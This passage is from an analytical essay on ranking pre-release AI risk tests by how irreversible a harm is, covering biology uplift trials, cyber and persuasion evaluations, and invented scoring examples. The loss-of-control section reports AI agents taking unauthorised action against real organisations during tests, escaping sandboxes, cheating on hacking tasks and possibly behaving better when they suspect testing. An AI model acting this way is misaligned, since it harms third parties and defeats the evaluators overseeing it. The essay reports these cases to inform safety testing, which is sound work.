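| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | "Instantaneous or irremediable"; catastrophic harm is also potentially irreversible | Physical; informational only through later attacks | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Physical; political if people lose control of AI; informational only through later attacks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
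| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | No criterion; uses severity and probability | None by name, though loss of control and election interference can be political | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | No general criterion; one threshold for an irreversible rise in the odds of catastrophe | A lasting rise in risk, which could lead to physical or political harm | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
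| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | No criterion; uses severity | None by name | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

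## Which AI risk domains each kind points to, and what tests can show

Companies use several criteria to choose which dangers to track, so their lists don't show which dangers they would track if irreversibility were the only criterion. We can work that out by asking what makes each kind of harm last and which uses of AI could cause it.

Physical irreversibility comes from destruction, so it points to AI that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to AI that controls dangerous equipment, such as in a chemical plant, where a mistake could kill people. Informational irreversibility comes from copying, so it points to knowledge useful for making weapons, stolen data, and the release or theft of model weights. Political irreversibility comes from leaving the people or institutions that could undo a harm unable to act, so it points to manipulation, surveillance, concentrated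 power and dependence.

Cyberattacks can cause all three kinds of irreversible harm, depending on the target. An attack on a hospital can kill patients, an attack on a laboratory can expose a weapon method, and an attack on an election authority can help a government stay in power. An attack on a bank with good backups may do no lasting harm. Loss of human control over an AI system can also involve all three kinds, because the system could cause any of these harms, leave copies of itself on computers that nobody thinks to check, and stop people from switching it off.

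| Domain | Kind of irreversibility | What a test before release can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Physical | How good the model's advice is and, for biology, whether novices do better with it | Whether anyone will attempt an attack |
| Control of dangerous equipment | Physical | How much of a procedure the model can run in simulation | Which machines people will connect it to |
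| Weapon-relevant knowledge and release of weights | Informational | What the model can do without its safeguards | Who will get copies |
| Cyberattacks, including data theft | Any of the three | How hard a hacking task the model can complete | What people will attack, and how well its owners have prepared |
| Loss of human control | Any of the three | How often the model breaks rules in staged situations | Whether it behaves the same way outside a test |
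| Manipulation | Political | How far a conversation changes opinions | Whether that changes who holds power |
| Surveillance | Political | Whether the model helps to track people | Who will use it, and under what laws |
| Concentrated power | Political | Very little so far | Who controls the model, and who could stop them |
| Dependence | Political | Almost nothing, since nobody relies on an unreleased model | Whether people keep the skills to work without it |

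### Biology

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps beginners make a virus is to put them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly split into a group of 76 who could use only the internet and a group of 77 who could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

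Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), although that gap could be due to chance. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

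This is less reassuring than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The novices may also have failed partly because the models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the trial for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According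 to the participants' notebooks, only 29 used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

Those 29 people may have been more capable than the others, so correct advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41 per cent. Still, the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier mistakes. A new trial could produce a different result, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

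Developers publish their own test results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic judged in November that its newer model, Mythos 5.2, was still below the CB-2 threshold. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,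 and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it is unclear what result would have crossed the threshold.

Tests of whether a model can operate equipment are at an earlier stage. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, to measure how much of the work it could do by itself. Public evidence is even scarcer for nuclear weapons, because much of the necessary information is secret.

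### Knowledge and model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so evaluators need to know what the model can do without them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards.

A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 had scored 44 per cent in 2025. This was only about three points higher than the score of GPT-6 Astra, which did better than GPT-6.2 on two other biology tests. These figures leave out questions that the model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

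The evaluators also found a weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it. They asked GPT-6.2 Astra to help get around the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. With the external filters off, the first version refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. This fix makes misuse through OpenAI's own service less likely, because an attacker who gets past the filters still has to overcome the model's refusals. It would do much less to stop someone who stole the weights, because they could train the refusals away.

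### Cyberattacks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks on average, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 48.6 per cent.

AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes human experts. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, equivalent to growing nearly sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight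 months, or slightly less than threefold growth in a year.

Two models then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the best models began to exceed what AISI's tests could measure. When a model can pass nearly every task, the result shows only the minimum it can do.

The scores also don't separate permanent harms from repairable ones. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software could help an attacker destroy patient records or help the hospital fix the flaw. To estimate which harms would be permanent, evaluators need to combine the model's score with information about likely targets and how well their owners have prepared.

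### Loss of control

Some of the best evidence about loss of control has come from cyber tests that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models breaking into the systems of three real organisations during tests. If an agent copies private data during a test, the test itself causes an informational harm that may be impossible to undo.

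Developers also deliberately test for loss of control. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) that it had weakened on purpose. A model could complete most tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

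This looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. The result alone can't show whether it learned to respect limits or became better at recognising when someone is checking. Cheating also makes test scores harder to interpret. All five models that AISI checked tried to get around the rules of its hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

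Many failures of control do little damage. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a fee to reach data, and Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately when it argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. This distinction is useful because staff who review a model's actions the next day may still be able to undo a reversible action, but they need to block an irreversible one beforehand.

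### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those in a control group that discussed something non-political with an AI.

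The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could earn cash bonuses. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that AI persuades people largely by giving them more claims. In a later experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

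Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among people in the political experiments who responded, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so about a seventh of the change lasted. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

An election can give a temporary change in opinion permanent consequences. If a party is losing by 49 per cent to 51, it needs slightly more than 1 per cent of voters to switch sides for one day. They may switch back within months, but by then the winner will be in office. The experiments don't show how likely this is, since voters can ignore a message or hear from the other side too.

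Surveillance could make persuasion more powerful if using personal information makes messages more persuasive, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a larger study that found only small effects.

### Concentrated power

Almost no published tests seem to measure whether a model would help a few people take or keep power. OpenAI's governance framework has no category for this. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threat models in Anthropic's August risk report as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

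Some tests measure abilities that could help someone gain power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of the model with less safety training was better than Opus 5 at planning and running the campaign, but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 also handled requests about tracking and surveillance less safely than Opus 5. These results matter if an ordinary customer wants to misuse the model, but they matter less if the person seeking power runs the company that trains it or a government that can demand a version without safeguards.

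Another relevant measure is how much AI speeds up a developer's own research. According to Thezvi, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. The estimate doesn't show who inside the company would control the results.

Evaluators could test the model itself more, for example by checking whether it follows plainly unlawful orders from a head of state or by looking for a secret loyalty. But to find out whether anyone could stop a person who controlled the model, they would have to examine the company, the army and the courts.

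### Why political harms are harder to test for

Biological results carry over fairly well from one place to another because cells and DNA behave in much the same way everywhere. A novice who can make a virus in one well-equipped laboratory can probably do it in another. Governments can also pay for suitable places for testing. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

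The effects of persuasive AI depend much more on the surrounding society. A model might barely change an election if every party has a similar one, but decide it if the government controls the only one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen rich organisations that can afford the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. It could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. A model's score on a persuasion test can't show which of these outcomes will happen.

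In biology too, risk depends on how a model is deployed. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of questions in a test of dangerous biological knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights, refused 29.2 per cent. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations it has approved. Safeguards can also be missing in actual use, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. Evaluators can repeat a biology test on each version of a model, with and without filters, but they can't repeat an election under different constitutions.

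Evidence about political harm must therefore come largely from observing how people use a model after release. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach to misuse in general, estimating how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of real operations.

### How one kind of harm leads to another

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leak of a weapon method has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an epidemic within 20 years, and that the epidemic would kill 10,000 people. On the day of the leak, the expected death toll is already 1,000, even though nobody has died.

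A disaster can give a government a reason to take emergency powers. After a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, the new Nazi-led government suspended basic civil liberties by a decree that stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. Such powers often end, however. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had expired by the spring of 2022. A disaster is more likely to cause political irreversibility if the government already wants to stay in power indefinitely and the emergency law has no end date.

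Entrenched power can also make physical and informational harms harder to repair. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. A government that hid an engineered epidemic in the same way could delay the search for a treatment while the disease spread to other countries.

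Because of these connections, a planner who considers only the first harm in a chain will underestimate some risks. One who assesses leaks, biological weapons and emergency powers separately could overestimate the total by counting the same 10,000 deaths under all three. To avoid both errors, a planner can follow each chain to its end, count each loss once, and record every point where a test might have helped to prevent it.

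## Which kind should count when testing is prioritised

After tracing each harm to its final effects, a planner still has to decide how much the permanence of a loss should count. Developers rarely explain how they set such priorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 10 per cent for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The framework states a general preference for high-risk domains but gives no detailed reasons for choosing its scenarios.

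### Three rules

The strictest option, the *in-principle rule*, counts only harm that is irreversible in principle. Its advantage is that people can apply it without predicting politics. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a country would ever remove its dictator, but they will agree that nobody can revive the people he killed. This also makes it hard for a company to stretch the rule to cover a favourite risk. Leaks and dictatorships count only for the deaths and other unrestorable losses they lead to. Because planners can't use irreversibility to rank one fatal harm above another (the discrimination problem), they also need estimates of probability and size.

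Under the *lasting-harm rule*, a planner counts all the harm that would remain after every feasible repair. The best argument for this rule is that reversibility in principle makes no difference to people who live with the harm until they die. For example, a woman might be 20 when a dictator takes power and die at 80 with him or his successors still in charge. The drawback is that someone has to forecast what governments, companies and voters will do for decades.

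Under the *prevention rule*, a planner counts lasting harm only to the extent that a test before release could prevent it. Testing priorities determine how testers spend their time, and time spent on a test that can't change anything is wasted, however terrible the harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the design of tests. It says that design should start from the decision somebody has to make and work towards the questions the test must answer.

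A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose a test has a 50 per cent chance of revealing that a model would help someone seize power, the developer then has a 50 per cent chance of responding, and the response has a 40 per cent chance of working. Testing would remove 10 per cent of the risk, but almost none if the person seeking power ran the company. Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities, so *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of this kind of testing, treats a test result as a lower bound on what a system can do.

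### An invented example

The three rules can produce different priorities. All the numbers in this example are invented. "Loss" is the size of a harm when it happens, on a single scale. "Pathogen misuse" covers people who use a model directly to make a pathogen, while "disclosed weapon knowledge" covers later attacks by people who learned a method from a leak, so no death counts under both.

| Domain | Probability | Loss | In-principle share | Lasting share | Share of risk testing could remove |
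|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen misuse | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Disclosed weapon knowledge | 1% | 200 | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Entrenched power | 0.5% | 600 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Infrastructure outage | 2% | 50 | 5% | 10% | 50% |

For entrenched power, the expected loss is 0.5 per cent of 600, or 3.0. The in-principle rule counts the tenth of this that is irreversible in principle, or 0.3. The lasting-harm rule counts the four-fifths that lasts, or 2.4. The prevention rule counts the tenth of that 2.4 that testing could remove, or 0.24.

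| Domain | No irreversibility criterion | In-principle rule | Lasting-harm rule | Prevention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen misuse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Disclosed weapon knowledge | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Entrenched power | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Infrastructure outage | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Pathogen misuse ranks first under the in-principle rule, entrenched power under the lasting-harm rule, and disclosed knowledge under the prevention rule. The outage ranks last under all three, although it could meet OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion because people would feel it immediately.

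The lasting-harm rule changes the ranking little. Entrenched power is already first and disclosed knowledge second without any irreversibility criterion. Only the outage moves much, falling from level with pathogen misuse to a tenth of its original score. The other three domains' scores barely change because their lasting shares are 80 per cent or more. A company that already ranks risks by expected loss would gain little from adopting the rule unless some of its largest risks were repairable.

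The prevention rule changes more, mainly because testing could remove so little of the risk from entrenched power. If a planner ignored permanence and multiplied the ordinary expected losses by the share that testing could remove, the scores in the same order would be 0.6, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. Disclosed knowledge would still come first, but the outage would move above entrenched power.

Small changes in the estimates can alter these rankings. Pathogen misuse would tie with disclosed knowledge under the prevention rule if its probability were 0.15 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Real estimates are uncertain by much more than that difference. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated an 18 per cent chance that centralised power would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions, with a confidence interval from 12.1 to 24.8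 per cent.

The time a test takes can also change the order. If pathogen tests took five weeks and tests for disclosed knowledge took ten, the pathogen tests would prevent more harm per week of testing (0.12 against 0.09) and should probably come first.

A planner should therefore publish the inputs as well as the ranking, so that other people can change the inputs and see how the ranking changes. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) does something similar for the risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. Its users can see which tests each score is based on and change how the dashboard combines them.

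### Scores as risk thresholds

Some safety-critical industries already set limits on expected harm. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers similar limits for AI. It distinguishes a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers safeguards.

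Risk thresholds let a company measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so divide its safety resources consistently. Capability thresholds set separately for each domain might allow much more risk in one than in another. But Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get the same benefit by estimating the risks without setting limits. They also consider current estimates too unreliable to decide whether a model is released. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

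Developers already mostly use capability thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these thresholds mainly reflect the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors, such as who might attack. Scores like those in the example could help by making a company state its assumptions about these factors, but the scores are too uncertain to determine the order of testing by themselves.

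A threshold also needs a time limit, which can unintentionally exclude lasting harms. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the limit. Most of the harm from an entrenched government would also fall outside it.

### Counting permanence twice

A common objection to any irreversibility criterion is that severity already includes permanence. In the example, someone might have set the loss from the outage at only 50 because it would end within a week. The lasting-harm rule then cuts its score to a tenth because people can repair the damage, so the outage loses points twice for being short.

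Long lists of criteria make this mistake easier. The risk researchers Klinke and Renn use eight criteria in *Prometheus unbound*, including *persistency*, which is how long damage lasts, and *irreversibility*, which means that nobody can restore the earlier situation. These are different properties, since the damage to a polluted lake that nobody cleans is persistent but reversible. But irreversible damage is also persistent, so a planner who added up the scores would count some harm twice.

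One possible way to check whether two criteria measure different things is to see whether their scores are correlated. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) does this for its own criteria, which include plausibility and likelihood, and concludes that they do measure different things. The check would be less conclusive for permanence and severity, because people might score the two quite differently even if they were thinking about duration each time.

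A better solution is to estimate the loss when it happens and then apply the lasting share, as the example is meant to do. Alternatively, a planner can use the recovery formula to add up the losses over all the years and leave out the lasting share, in which case persistence needs no separate criterion.

Irreversibility would still matter because it makes testing before release more valuable. A planner can include this in the prevention rule by counting only the harm that later monitoring and repair would not prevent. Suppose tests could remove half the risk of an outage, but engineers would remove four-fifths of that half after the first small failures. Testing before release then removes only an extra 10 per cent of the risk. If nobody could correct anything after the release of a pathogen, testing for pathogen misuse would keep its full 60 per cent reduction. This seems the soundest use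 of irreversibility, because it reflects what testing can achieve without counting any harm for more than its size.

### A bias towards what is easy to measure

The prevention rule favours domains that already have good tests, which may not be the domains that matter most. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares common AI benchmarks with the risks that the EU's rules address. Those risks depend on what a model can do, how it tends to behave and where people use it, but the benchmarks mostly measure performance and basic abilities.

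This bias can sustain itself. If entrenched power scores only 0.24, nobody funds research into better tests, so the score stays at 0.24. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may want to begin with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as deaths, but add that regulators shouldn't neglect harder ones, such as disinformation and disruption of society, which need suitable measures first.

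The planner can answer this objection by scoring research into new tests separately. If research raised the share of entrenched-power risk that testing could remove from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, the domain's score would rise from 0.24 to 0.96, above that of disclosed knowledge. With a one in four chance of success, the research would add an expected 0.18, while improving pathogen tests so that they removed 70 per cent of the risk instead of 60 would add 0.1.

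Research can't overcome every obstacle, though. No one can predict from testing a model whether a court will enforce an election result three years later. If most of the risk depends on things that can't be predicted from testing, 40 per cent is unattainable.

### Disagreement about which entrenchment is harmful

Nearly everyone agrees that an epidemic is bad, but people disagree more about entrenchment. Some see a court that can overrule the legislature as a safeguard, while others see it as minority rule. A company that scores entrenched power may therefore seem to be taking sides, and it may also be judging its own power. The in-principle rule avoids most of this dispute, which is an advantage for a company with customers in many countries.

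One reply is that people also disagree about how to treat deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Companies also make such judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, even if they decline to score the risk. The reply is only partly convincing, because the regulators in the survey all regarded the deaths as bad and differed only about how much risk to accept.

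It would help to count only entrenchment that takes away people's means of reversing it, whatever policies the ruler pursues. This would include a popular dictator who cancelled elections, but not an expensive pension that voters could still repeal. People with opposing politics could accept this definition, although they would still argue about borderline cases, such as a constitutional rule that a small minority can protect indefinitely.

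They would also argue about how large the loss is. On the severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, authoritarian lock-in and the death of more than a million people both count as catastrophic. The study acknowledges that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. In the invented example, a similar hundredfold increase would raise the prevention-rule score for entrenched power from 0.24 to 24, far above all the other scores. No test can show which severity value is right, so a planner should calculate the scores with several values.

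Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set acceptable levels of risk. That is reasonable for epidemics and outages, but less so for entrenched power, because the government that appoints the regulators may be trying to entrench itself.

### Reasons to call every risk irreversible

If permanent risks receive a larger share of the testing budget, teams have a reason to describe their own risks as permanent. If the team working on outages claimed a lasting share of 100 per cent, its score under the lasting-harm rule would rise from 0.1 to 1.0, the same as pathogen misuse. If every team made the same claim, the scores would return to the ordinary expected losses and the criterion would have no effect.

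A company that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest involving outside assessors and dividing each estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps an attacker come up with the idea and another how much it helps with releasing the pathogen, so nobody could easily manipulate the overall estimate. Companies could divide estimates of permanence in the same way, asking one group what a repair would cost and another whether anyone would pay for it.

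Companies could also agree on the weights before they know which risk the weights will favour. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure against damage by AI agents, gives each type of action a weight from 0 to 1 for irreversibility.

| Action by an AI agent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Changing a file whose earlier versions are saved | 0.10 |
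| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Making a committed payment | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

Insurers can change these defaults if, for example, a customer has good backups, and they separately score how far the damage spreads. A sent email has a higher weight than a restorable deletion, which makes sense because the sender can't count on recalling it. The weights are easier to check than a lasting share for a dictatorship, since an engineer can try to restore a deleted file.

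History is the best check on claims about how long political harms will last. Countries have often recovered from declines in democracy, so anyone who claims that 80 per cent of the harm from entrenched power would last should explain why AI would make recovery rarer.

### Catastrophes that build up

The example treats each domain as a separate event, with its own probability and loss. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this is only one way an existential catastrophe could happen. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control of the world's resources to pursue its goal, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

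Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

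The outage comes last under all three rules, but it could come first if society were fragile enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one outage in twenty would lead to a permanent collapse with a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from that route alone is 2 per cent × 5 per cent × 10,000, or 10, which is more than the total for all four domains under any of the rules. A planner who ignored the condition of society when scoring the outage would miss nearly all of this loss.

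Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a collapse is unlikely because earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that disruption spreads quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

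Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage of her account because it directs attention to early warning signs and the points where effects combine. This is a good reason to try to track accumulative risks, but it doesn't show that anyone can. She acknowledges that the monitoring systems need significant development and that researchers still lack good methods for calculating how small risks combine.

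Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophes are less plausible than decisive ones, and wants safety researchers to give both equal attention. That doesn't mean running equal numbers of tests for each before release, because a test can measure whether a model would help with a particular cyberattack, but not how much trust people will have left in their institutions when the attack comes. She recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies for accumulative risks that would monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators monitor the banking system.

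In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive AI. She argues that the model would have to be more complicated to allow for more ways a catastrophe could happen. The scoring example would too, because it has no term for how one domain affects another.

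### When testing can do little

Under the prevention rule, entrenched power scores about a quarter as high as disclosed knowledge. That is a reason to test for it less, but not to put less effort into preventing it. If testing removed as much risk as it could in every domain, the remaining lasting harm would be 2.16 for entrenched power, 0.9 for disclosed knowledge, 0.4 for pathogen misuse and 0.05 for the outage, so entrenched power would have the greatest need for other protections.

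Experts seem to think that such protections could work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their estimates of how far practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe. The estimated chance fell from 21 per cent to 12 for weapons and cyberattacks, a reduction of about 43 per cent, and from 18 per cent to 11 for centralised power, a reduction of about 39 per cent. Each expert may have imagined different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the risk from centralised power is much harder to reduce. The study attributes much of the remaining risk to market structure and other conditions that safeguards inside a model can't fix, and assigns these to competition policy, labour protections and government.

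Matching the management strategy to the type of risk is an established idea. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, sort risks into classes and pair them with different strategies. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar approach to AI. If researchers can measure how much a model helps people make weapons, a strict capability threshold could stop its development or release. Misinformation depends more on how people use a model, so Raman and colleagues suggest limiting the model's use in certain areas or requiring safeguards instead of halting development.

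Deployment limits can also help when a test result is inconclusive. Raman and colleagues propose that regulators ban a model from sensitive areas, such as healthcare or lending, while its risks there remain very uncertain. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, since nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. They also warn against judging each open model only by how much risk it adds to the last one, because small increases could add up.

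Monitoring suits harms that develop slowly enough to interrupt, such as a benefits office losing its trained caseworkers. It is less useful for a leaked weapon method, which nobody can take back. Law is the main tool against entrenched power, if it is in place before anyone attempts a takeover.

A risk given low priority for testing will be neglected if each organisation assumes that another is dealing with it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that responsibility shared among many organisations can end up belonging to none of them. A developer that decides to test less for a serious risk should therefore name the tool that covers the risk instead, who is responsible for it, and how anyone would know if it was failing.
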